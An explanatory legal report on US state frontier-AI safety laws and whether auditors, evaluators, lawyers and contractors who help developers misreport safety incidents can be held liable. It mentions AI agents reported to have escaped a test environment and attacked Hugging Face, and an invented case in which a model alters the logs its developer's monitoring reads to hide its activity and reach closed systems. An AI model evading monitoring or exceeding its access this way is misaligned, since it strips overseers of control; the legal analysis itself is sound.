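# Enforcement Against Third Parties Who Help AI Developers Misreport Safety and Incident Information

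## What AI developers must report, and who helps them report it

Three American states require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report certain dangerous events to the government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share much of SB 53's wording and take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and complained that Congress had passed nothing similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). A law firm's commentary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as a de facto national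 standard because developers of such models will operate in all three states.

All three laws also forbid a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about the risks of its models, and they aim their penalties at the developer. But outsiders do some of the work behind a safety report. An evaluation firm may test the model, an auditor may check the developer's compliance, and a lawyer may draft the notice that goes to the state. When the report is false, one of them may have helped, knowingly or not. Enforcement against third parties concerns whether such an outsider should be held responsible and who should be able to bring the case.

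### What a developer must publish

The laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the publishing duties apply only to large frontier developers.

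Nearly everything in the laws depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

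A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the response to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies, but the developer must now comply with its framework, and breaking a commitment in it violates state law.

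Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It can set a different schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it.

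### What counts as an incident, and how fast the report is due

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define it in almost the same words, as any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
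- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception of the developer's monitoring can qualify before anyone has come to harm.

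The deadlines differ more than the definitions do:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
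| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, likewise | 24 hours, likewise |
| Ordinary report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
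| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required of large developers |

In each state, the reporting deadline starts to run when the developer discovers, determines or learns something. If a contractor finds the evidence first and keeps quiet, the developer may honestly believe that no deadline is running. None of the three laws settles whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's.

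Not every alarming event qualifies as a reportable incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definition may explain why. An intrusion that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model also deceived its own developer's monitoring and the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both conditions require judgment, and a developer will often ask a lawyer to decide whether they are met.

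The public will not see most of this material. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from their public-records laws, and the agencies will publish only anonymized, aggregated information once a year. A false framework or transparency report can mislead anyone who reads the developer's website, whereas a false incident notice misleads a state agency, and investors or customers would have little chance of learning that the notice existed.

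### The ban on false statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement their frameworks or whether they comply with them. The laws do not define "materially", but the term presumably covers an invented test result and not a wrong release date.

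The ban applies to statements on a particular subject and does not specify their form, so on its face it covers interviews and blog posts as well as filings. It does not mention incident reports by name, but most false ones would still fall under it, because a developer can hardly misdescribe a critical safety incident without misdescribing its management of catastrophic risk. Failing to send a required incident report is a separate violation of the reporting duty, even if the developer has said nothing false.

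There is one exception, for a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely believes the company's models are safe but has never asked for the test results probably meets the first condition and fails the second.

A developer can cite outsiders' work, such as a clean audit or a passing result from an evaluation firm, as obvious evidence that its statement was reasonable. This evidence should not protect a developer that knew the statement was false, because it did not act in good faith. The case is harder when the outsider misled the developer, for example when an evaluator invents a result to finish a job on time. If the developer honestly repeats that result and has reason to trust it, the exception would probably protect the developer. The penalty clauses name only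 developers, so a false safety claim could reach the public without any penalty under the three laws.

### Penalties, and who may seek them

California sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois use the same cap for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large.

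These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not face these penalties. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them, and the state agency can charge them $1,000 a day for failing to file it or for leaving false information in it uncorrected.

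Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. This is public enforcement, meaning action by a government body such as an attorney general or a regulator. The alternative is a private right of action, which lets private parties sue over a violation themselves. The New York and Illinois laws expressly state that they create no such right. SB 53 has no such statement, but it says that the penalty is recoverable "only by the Attorney General". Its whistleblower provisions, which protect certain employees, work differently. All three laws preserve remedies under other law, so private plaintiffs keep any claims they have under older statutes or doctrines.

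In February 2026, the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). In September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group alleged that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Even if the group is right, SB 53 gives it no way to collect a penalty. It can publish its findings and try to persuade the Attorney General to act.

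California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These claims are also unproven. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. It lists two OpenAI entities and a hundred unidentified "Doe" defendants, and names no auditor, evaluator or other outsider.

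Lawyers call the party with the legal duty the primary violator. Under these laws, that is the developer that makes the false report. An outsider who contributes to the false report is a secondary actor, or more plainly a helper. These terms depend on who has the legal duty, so a lawyer who thought up the whole deception would still be a secondary actor under SB 53, and the company that followed the advice would be the primary violator.

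### What each outsider contributes

An auditor gives an independent opinion on whether the developer has followed the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only Illinois requires such an audit, though a developer elsewhere can commission one. The lead auditor signs the audit report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. Readers who cannot inspect the developer's systems have to rely on the auditor's signed opinion.

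A model evaluator is involved earlier in the process. It tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior, and the developer uses the results in risk assessments that it summarizes publicly. Readers of a summary cannot tell that a result is missing, so an evaluator can make a report misleading by leaving something out, even if everything it writes is true.

Lawyers mostly help by making judgments and drafting the notice. They judge whether an event fits the definition of a critical safety incident, when the 72-hour reporting period began, and which passages the developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They can do all of this without being named on the document.

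Communications advisers write up the developer's account for the press and the public. They usually rely on what the developer tells them and have no access to the test logs. Technical contractors may build the test environment, run the monitoring software or store the logs, so they can learn of an incident before the developer's managers do. However, they may never write anything that an outsider reads.

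Events in 2026 show that outsiders can learn of an incident before the developer or the public does. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed further breakouts by AI agents, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

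None of this is a finding that anyone misreported. A late disclosure breaks no reporting duty if the event was not a critical safety incident. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack and raised the alarm, and the researchers revealed incidents, but a contractor or evaluator with the same knowledge and a paying client might have kept quiet. The three laws let members of the public report incidents to the state, so a contractor or evaluator could do so, but the laws do not require it. The agencies must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review reports from the public.

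### An invented case with five helpers

In this fictional case, it is 2028 and all three laws are fully in force. A large frontier developer with offices in California, New York and Illinois uses its newest model internally to write software. The location matters because New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

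Suppose that during ordinary work, outside any test, a model alters the log entries that its developer's monitoring software reads and, with its activity hidden, gains access to systems the developer had closed to it. The developer's engineers discover what happened and conclude that the model could do the same in a far more dangerous setting. Even if no one is hurt, this is a critical safety incident, because the model deceived its developer's monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

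It sends none. When the next quarterly summary of internal-use risk falls due, it sends each state a notice which says that its monitoring worked as intended throughout the period. Five outsiders have a part in this:

- The auditor learns of the event during the annual audit and signs a clean report anyway.
- The evaluator had earlier run a test in which the model tried to evade monitoring. The developer asks it to drop the result from its write-up, and it does.
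- The lawyer knows what happened and drafts the false notice. The developer sends it under its own name, and the lawyer signs nothing.
- The publicist writes a press statement praising the developer's monitoring. She repeats what the developer told her and has no reason to doubt it.
- The contractor that maintains the log storage sees the altered entries, understands them, and says nothing to anyone.

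The developer has committed at least two violations in each state by failing to report an incident and making a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception does not apply because the developer knew the truth. The maximum penalty for those two violations is $2 million in California. It is $4 million each in New York and Illinois if the second violation counts as a later one, for a total of $10 million across the three states. The laws do not specify whether a violation counts as later only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If a ruling is required, the total falls to $6 million.

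None of the helpers owes anything under the same penalty clauses, although their conduct differs a great deal. The auditor and the lawyer each knew the truth and produced a document that hid it, but the public sees only the auditor's name. The publicist spread a falsehood without knowing it was false. The contractor knew as much as the lawyer did but only stayed silent. The evaluator's conduct is the hardest to classify because it depends largely on what the evaluator understood when it agreed to the client's request to leave out a test. A client may have an ordinary reason for such a request, such as a fault in the test's design, and this client may have offered one.

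## What the AI laws say about auditors and other helpers

The penalty clauses in the three frontier laws apply only to developers, but legislators have also considered measures against auditors. In 2024 California's lawmakers passed a bill that included a fine for auditors who lie, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026 they enacted a law creating a registry from which the state can remove an auditor for misconduct. Illinois requires audits but sets no penalty for signing a false one. These texts hardly mention lawyers, publicists or technical contractors.

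### The fine California almost adopted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's compliance, describe any noncompliance and sign the report. The bill also provided that an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the auditor's report."

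The word "knowingly" narrowed this ban a good deal. An auditor who copied a false test result from the developer's files without checking it would not have broken the ban. However, the penalty clause also covered auditors who broke the bill's other audit rules "intentionally or with reckless disregard", and those rules included regulations that a state agency was supposed to write. The state might have been able to penalize a reckless auditor under those regulations, depending on what they required.

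The Attorney General could have sought up to $50,000 from an auditor for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. If a developer's violation injured someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million, 200 times the maximum for an auditor's first violation. The bill's wording also let the Attorney General seek injunctions, damages and punitive damages for any violation, presumably including an auditor's.

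The penalty clause seems to contain two drafting errors. It cites paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires the developer to publish a redacted report, where the drafters probably meant paragraph (7), the ban on misrepresentation. It also ties the $50,000 limit to a first violation of a different section, which regulates companies that run large computing clusters. The wrong paragraph number would have mattered little, because an auditor who knowingly lied would also have broken an audit rule intentionally. But an auditor's lawyers could have disputed how the misplaced $50,000 limit applied.

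SB 1047 also prohibited a developer's contractors and subcontractors from making false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only where the statement violated other state law, so the ban would have added little. A disclosure rule might have been more useful. It required the developer to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance with contact information for any third party it had relied on to validate that compliance, so an investigator who doubted the statement would have known whom to contact.

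Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no rule for auditors.

### Illinois requires the audit but penalizes only the developer

The Illinois law differs from the other two mainly in requiring an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a significant new obligation. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, requires the developer to retain a competent third party with experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents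 that the public sees only in part.

A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so an auditor can't own shares in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, so the auditor can't earn a bonus for a clean report. The developer still chooses the auditor, though, and nothing in the Act stops it from replacing a critical auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

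The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methodology and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results. Because "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgment, an auditor accused of hiding a deviation would probably reply that it had seemed minor.

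If the certification is a lie, the Act does not penalize the person who signed it. The ban on false statements binds only developers. It does not use the Act's broader term "person", which includes individuals, firms and groups acting in concert and would cover an auditor and its staff.

The main penalty clause lists failure to have a third party perform an independent audit as a violation. If an auditor sold a clean opinion, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had never obtained an independent audit. If that argument succeeded, the developer would pay the penalty, and the auditor would owe the state nothing under the Act. The smaller daily penalty for missing or false ownership disclosures applies to "any person", but only for that person's own disclosure, so it would not cover an audit report.

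The Act also does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported its critical safety incidents. The audit is limited to compliance with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on false statements. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Incidents may still come up in the audit, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the auditor must check whether the developer follows its framework.

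In the invented case, the developer's false notice to Illinois violated Section 10, so an auditor who knew of both the deception and the notice could not honestly certify compliance. A less thorough auditor might never have compared the logs with the notice, and the Act does not clearly require that comparison.

#### What the state can see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either office can request access to the report, but the Act still allows redactions. The developer makes the redactions, although the report is about its own conduct, and must describe and justify them as far as the reason for secrecy permits. SB 1047 was stricter, because it gave California's Attorney General access to the unredacted report on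 request.

This makes a dishonest audit hard to detect. To show that an auditor lied, an investigator has to compare the certification with what the auditor saw, and the relevant passage may be blacked out. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the public-records law if the state obtains them, so legislators evidently expected that it would obtain some, perhaps through a subpoena in a lawsuit.

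However, there may be few working papers to obtain. The developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking, make the auditor review documents on the premises, and stop it from copying or keeping them. These restrictions have a security purpose, since the documents could help someone steal or misuse a model. But the restrictions also make it harder to prove what an auditor knew, and harder for an honest auditor to defend its work years later.

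### California's registry of auditors

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. California added to it on September 9, 2026, by enacting two laws about auditors. AB 1405, whose successive drafts appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

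A covered AI audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required, so it would have had no effect on SB 53, which requires none. The enacted definition would seem to include an audit that a developer voluntarily commissions to check its compliance with its SB 53 framework.

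The definition probably leaves out an evaluation firm that only tests whether a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon, because such a firm may never look at the developer's controls. A lawyer who drafts an incident notice or a contractor who stores logs does not conduct an audit.

The independence rules for registered auditors are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not audit work that they materially designed or carried out for the client. An individual may not look for a job with the client while taking part in the audit, and the auditor may not assign anyone who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so an individual may start negotiating as soon as the audit is over.

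The report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. If an auditor agrees to skip an awkward topic and doesn't disclose the omission, the agency can cite a specific violation even if every sentence in the report is true. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its results for at least 10 years. That could be difficult if the same audit is meant to satisfy Illinois law, under which the developer may forbid the auditor to keep documents.

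#### The ban that disappeared

A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 draft describes a prohibition on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, in almost the same words as SB 1047. The marked-up text on the CalMatters page shows that legislators struck the prohibition while rewriting the bill, and the enacted law does not contain it.

An auditor who lies still violates AB 1405. The law requires auditors to use independent, objective and impartial judgment in reporting findings, and to include the audit's results and supporting documents in the report. The agency can remove an auditor for any violation without proving that the auditor acted knowingly, which could make its case easier than under the deleted ban. An auditor sued under another law might cite the deletion as a sign that legislators did not want a specific offense of misrepresentation.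 That argument looks weak because the remaining rules forbid the same conduct.

#### Removal and referral

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The auditor's own staff are probably the best source of such reports, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations. The agency may then investigate. Before removing an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal.

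The law doesn't specify how an auditor would cure a false report. If issuing a corrected version is enough, an auditor that knowingly signs a false report could keep its registration after being caught. The law also doesn't specify how long a removal lasts or whether a removed auditor can register again. The agency could settle these points by regulation.

A violation can also be referred to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 contains no fine, so the Attorney General would have to base any penalty on a different statute. How much losing its registration would deter an auditor depends on how much of its income comes from this work.

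The agency's powers to investigate, remove and refer cover only violations by registered auditors. Someone who sells covered audits without registering breaks the law, but AB 1405 provides no sanction for it. An auditor that kept selling them after the agency removed it would also face no sanction under the bill. The state would again need another statute to stop either one.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It treats their reports in much the same way, as long as the reports cover the required subjects. If the agency determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify them and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The board then investigates under its existing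 powers and reports its findings and any resulting action to the agency.

An accountant may have more to lose than other auditors, since the board that hears the complaint also licenses accountants. But the procedure is oddly drafted, because the agency has to determine that a violation occurred before the board investigates, yet the clause that lets the agency investigate excludes accountants. The text also doesn't make clear whether the agency could remove an accountant from the registry itself or would have to leave discipline to the board.

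None of this would affect the auditor in the invented case, who signed the clean report in 2028, before registration becomes compulsory.

### Verification organizations under SB 813

The second California law, SB 813, creates an optional status for auditors with special expertise in assessing the risks of AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The Government Operations Agency can designate such an auditor as an "independent verification organization", and by January 1, 2028 it must write procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end a designation. The procedures must provide for considering:

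- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the organization's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- failure to keep adequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

SB 813 therefore contains the reference to misrepresentation that legislators removed from AB 1405, but without the word "knowingly". It applies to far fewer auditors, however, because SB 813 does not require organizations to seek a designation or developers to hire a designated organization. The list is also only a set of factors to consider, so the agency will have to decide whether one false report is enough to end a designation and whether an honest mistake should count.

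An organization that lost its designation could presumably continue as an ordinary registered auditor unless the agency also removed it from the registry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of the law that would have created a state commission to write procedures for suspending or terminating the registration of AI auditors generally, as well as criteria for designating verification organizations. The enacted law drops the commission and limits the suspension procedures to designated organizations.

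Under Section 8898.4, SB 813 does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard" issued under it. An injured person therefore could not win a case under SB 813 against a verification organization merely by showing that it had departed from a standard. SB 813 neither creates nor blocks deception claims under other laws. The limit should not protect an organization that lied, because a deception claim would rest on the lie and not only on the departure from a standard.

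The same section covers lawsuits over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system. In those lawsuits, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or that the developer misled the auditor.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer was careful until the injured person proved otherwise. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. They have less to gain from a false certificate under the enacted version, although a clean audit still has some value as evidence.

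### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act does not give auditors a role, and none of the amended law's ten sections is about audits. The amendment also cut the penalties, which fall only on developers, to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster.

New York could add detail later through regulations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the law gives rulemaking authority to the new office within the Department of Financial Services. But an agency's rules generally have to stay within the statute that authorizes them, and the Act penalizes only developers, so the office would have difficulty creating a fine for evaluators or lawyers.

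The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach to the most capable models. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request. The fine does not extend to an outsider who prepared the information. Under Article 91, a client remains fully responsible if its lawyer answers a request on its behalf and the answer is misleading.

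The same Act does allow fines on some private checkers, called "notified bodies", which EU member states authorize to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Under Article 99, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaching duties such as staying independent and conducting assessments properly. Notified bodies don't audit frontier developers' safety reports, so these fines would not apply to the kind of auditor that Illinois requires. But they show that a legislature can impose large fines on checkers as well as on the companies they check.

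### The White House accord and federal preemption

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal penalty for a developer that breaks it or for an outsider who helps conceal the breach. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might still violate a general law against deception.

Congress could also override the state rules by passing a national law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. The White House (2026) has put forward a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in a copy dated July 1. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan dated June 2, opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. Neither version was law, so neither could override a state's rules for auditors.

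Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then comply with those instead. To qualify, the federal standards must require independent audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting, so the federal route could provide a more useful check. A developer that chose that route and failed to meet the federal standards would violate the Illinois Act.

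The sanctions that these laws and the accord provide against helpers are as follows:

| Law | Helper covered | Sanction on the helper | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Auditors; contractors only for false statements that also broke other state law | For auditors, up to $50,000, then $100,000 per violation, with a $10 million total for related violations | Attorney General |
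| California SB 53 | None | None | None against helpers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors have duties, but no helper faces a penalty | None | None against helpers |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None | None against helpers |
| California AB 1405, most auditors (from 2029) | Registered auditors | Removal from the registry; referral for action under other laws | Government Operations Agency; Attorney General or another authority after referral |
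| California AB 1405, accountants (from 2029) | Licensed accountants and accounting firms | Discipline under the accountancy board's existing powers; removal from the registry unclear | California Board of Accountancy, after notice from the agency |
| California SB 813 (procedures due by 2028) | Designated verification organizations | Suspension or loss of designation | Government Operations Agency |
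| EU AI Act, Article 101 | None | None | European Commission, against model providers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Notified bodies that assess high-risk systems | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Member states |
| White House accord (2026) | None | None, because the accord is voluntary | None |

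## When help becomes unlawful: knowledge and substantial assistance

Legislators' sanctions for AI auditors don't cover the lawyer, the publicist and the contractor in the invented case, but the older law of aiding and abetting applies to any profession. Under that law, a helper can be liable along with the wrongdoer if three elements are met: another party commits a wrong, the helper knows of it, and the helper's assistance is substantial. The rule began in criminal law, and courts adapted it for torts, which are civil wrongs that an injured person can sue over.

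### Where the elements come from

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under section 876(b), a helper is liable for the harm that another person's tort causes to a victim if the helper knows that the person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement.

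The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Bernard Welch was a serial burglar who killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, and nobody claimed she knew about the killing. But she had lived with Welch for five years while he grew rich without a job. She kept the books for his sales of stolen goods, had his customers write checks to her, and falsified her tax returns at his direction.

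The court held Hamilton liable for Halberstam's death. Her bookkeeping turned stolen goods into usable money, which every burglary depended on, and violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary. The judges drew three requirements from earlier cases:

1. The person whom the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The defendant must be generally aware, when helping, of having a role in illegal or tortious activity.
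3. The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the main violation.

The court looked at six factors to decide whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was absent from the burglary, but her relationship with Welch was close and her help lasted for years.

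The first requirement rules out some cases that look like aiding. If the good-faith exception protects a developer that honestly repeated an evaluator's invented result, there is no violation for the evaluator to aid. Holding the evaluator responsible would then require suing it for its own deception. If a lawyer drafts a false notice and the developer never sends it, there is no completed tort for the lawyer to have aided.

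### Why ordinary service is usually not enough

In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. In *Taamneh*, one victim's relatives sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids a terrorist act "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that recommendation algorithms had spread its videos, and that the companies had removed too little of the material.

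The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. The relatives had met the first two *Halberstam* requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they played some part in its activities. They did not meet the third, because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users and the relatives did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack.

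The Supreme Court weighed knowledge and assistance together. A plaintiff needs strong evidence that the helper meant to take part in the wrong if the help was slight or remote, but a court can infer that intention more readily if the help was direct and extraordinary. The justices criticized the lower court for treating the six factors separately, when all of them bear on whether the helper consciously and culpably took part.

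A lawyer who knowingly writes a false statement in a developer's safety report has helped directly, so a court would need little further evidence of intent. A company that only hosts the developer's website has a much more remote connection to the false statement, so a plaintiff would need evidence such as an email showing that the host wanted the deception to succeed.

The justices worried that a looser rule would make telephone companies liable for drug deals and mail carriers liable for the letters they deliver. They also relied on the principle that the law generally does not punish inaction. A bystander who watches a robbery without calling the police does not aid the robbery unless an independent duty required them to act.

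Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same ideas to gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that seven manufacturers had aided illegal sales by American dealers whose guns reached drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits against gun makers over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves broken gun laws. Mexico relied on the federal rule that punishes anyone who aids a federal crime as if they had committed it.

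Mexico also lost unanimously. The justices explained that aiding usually means helping with specific wrongful acts, that omissions rarely count without a duty to act, and that routine business that occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to count. Mexico had not identified the dealers or the sales. By its own account, the manufacturers sold to law-abiding and rogue dealers on equal terms, through distributors. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* describes a separate opinion in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the complaint's "core flaw" was its failure to allege specific violations of law.

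The justices contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and kept selling after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the pharmacy had actively encouraged the doctor's purchases while knowing what they were for.

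An auditor or a lawyer does custom work for one known client, which makes its position closer to the pharmacy's than to Twitter's. It can't easily argue that it treated the developer like a billion other customers. A company that sells identical log storage to hundreds of clients can make that argument much more convincingly. Custom work does not prove knowledge, though, because honest auditors also write custom reports.

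Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two federal prosecutions to show what kinds of help suggest intent. Employees of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, edited the ads to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. A jury convicted three of its officers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx shipped drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same delivery service as other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

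Just Security draws three factors from this contrast: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served the unlawful conduct, and whether the defendant had shaped its business around that conduct. All three would weigh against a consultant who coaches developers on describing incidents so that no state agency will recognize them. The comparison is only a rough guide because the FedEx case ended without a ruling on intent, and the Backpage convictions were for a separate offense with a similar intent requirement.

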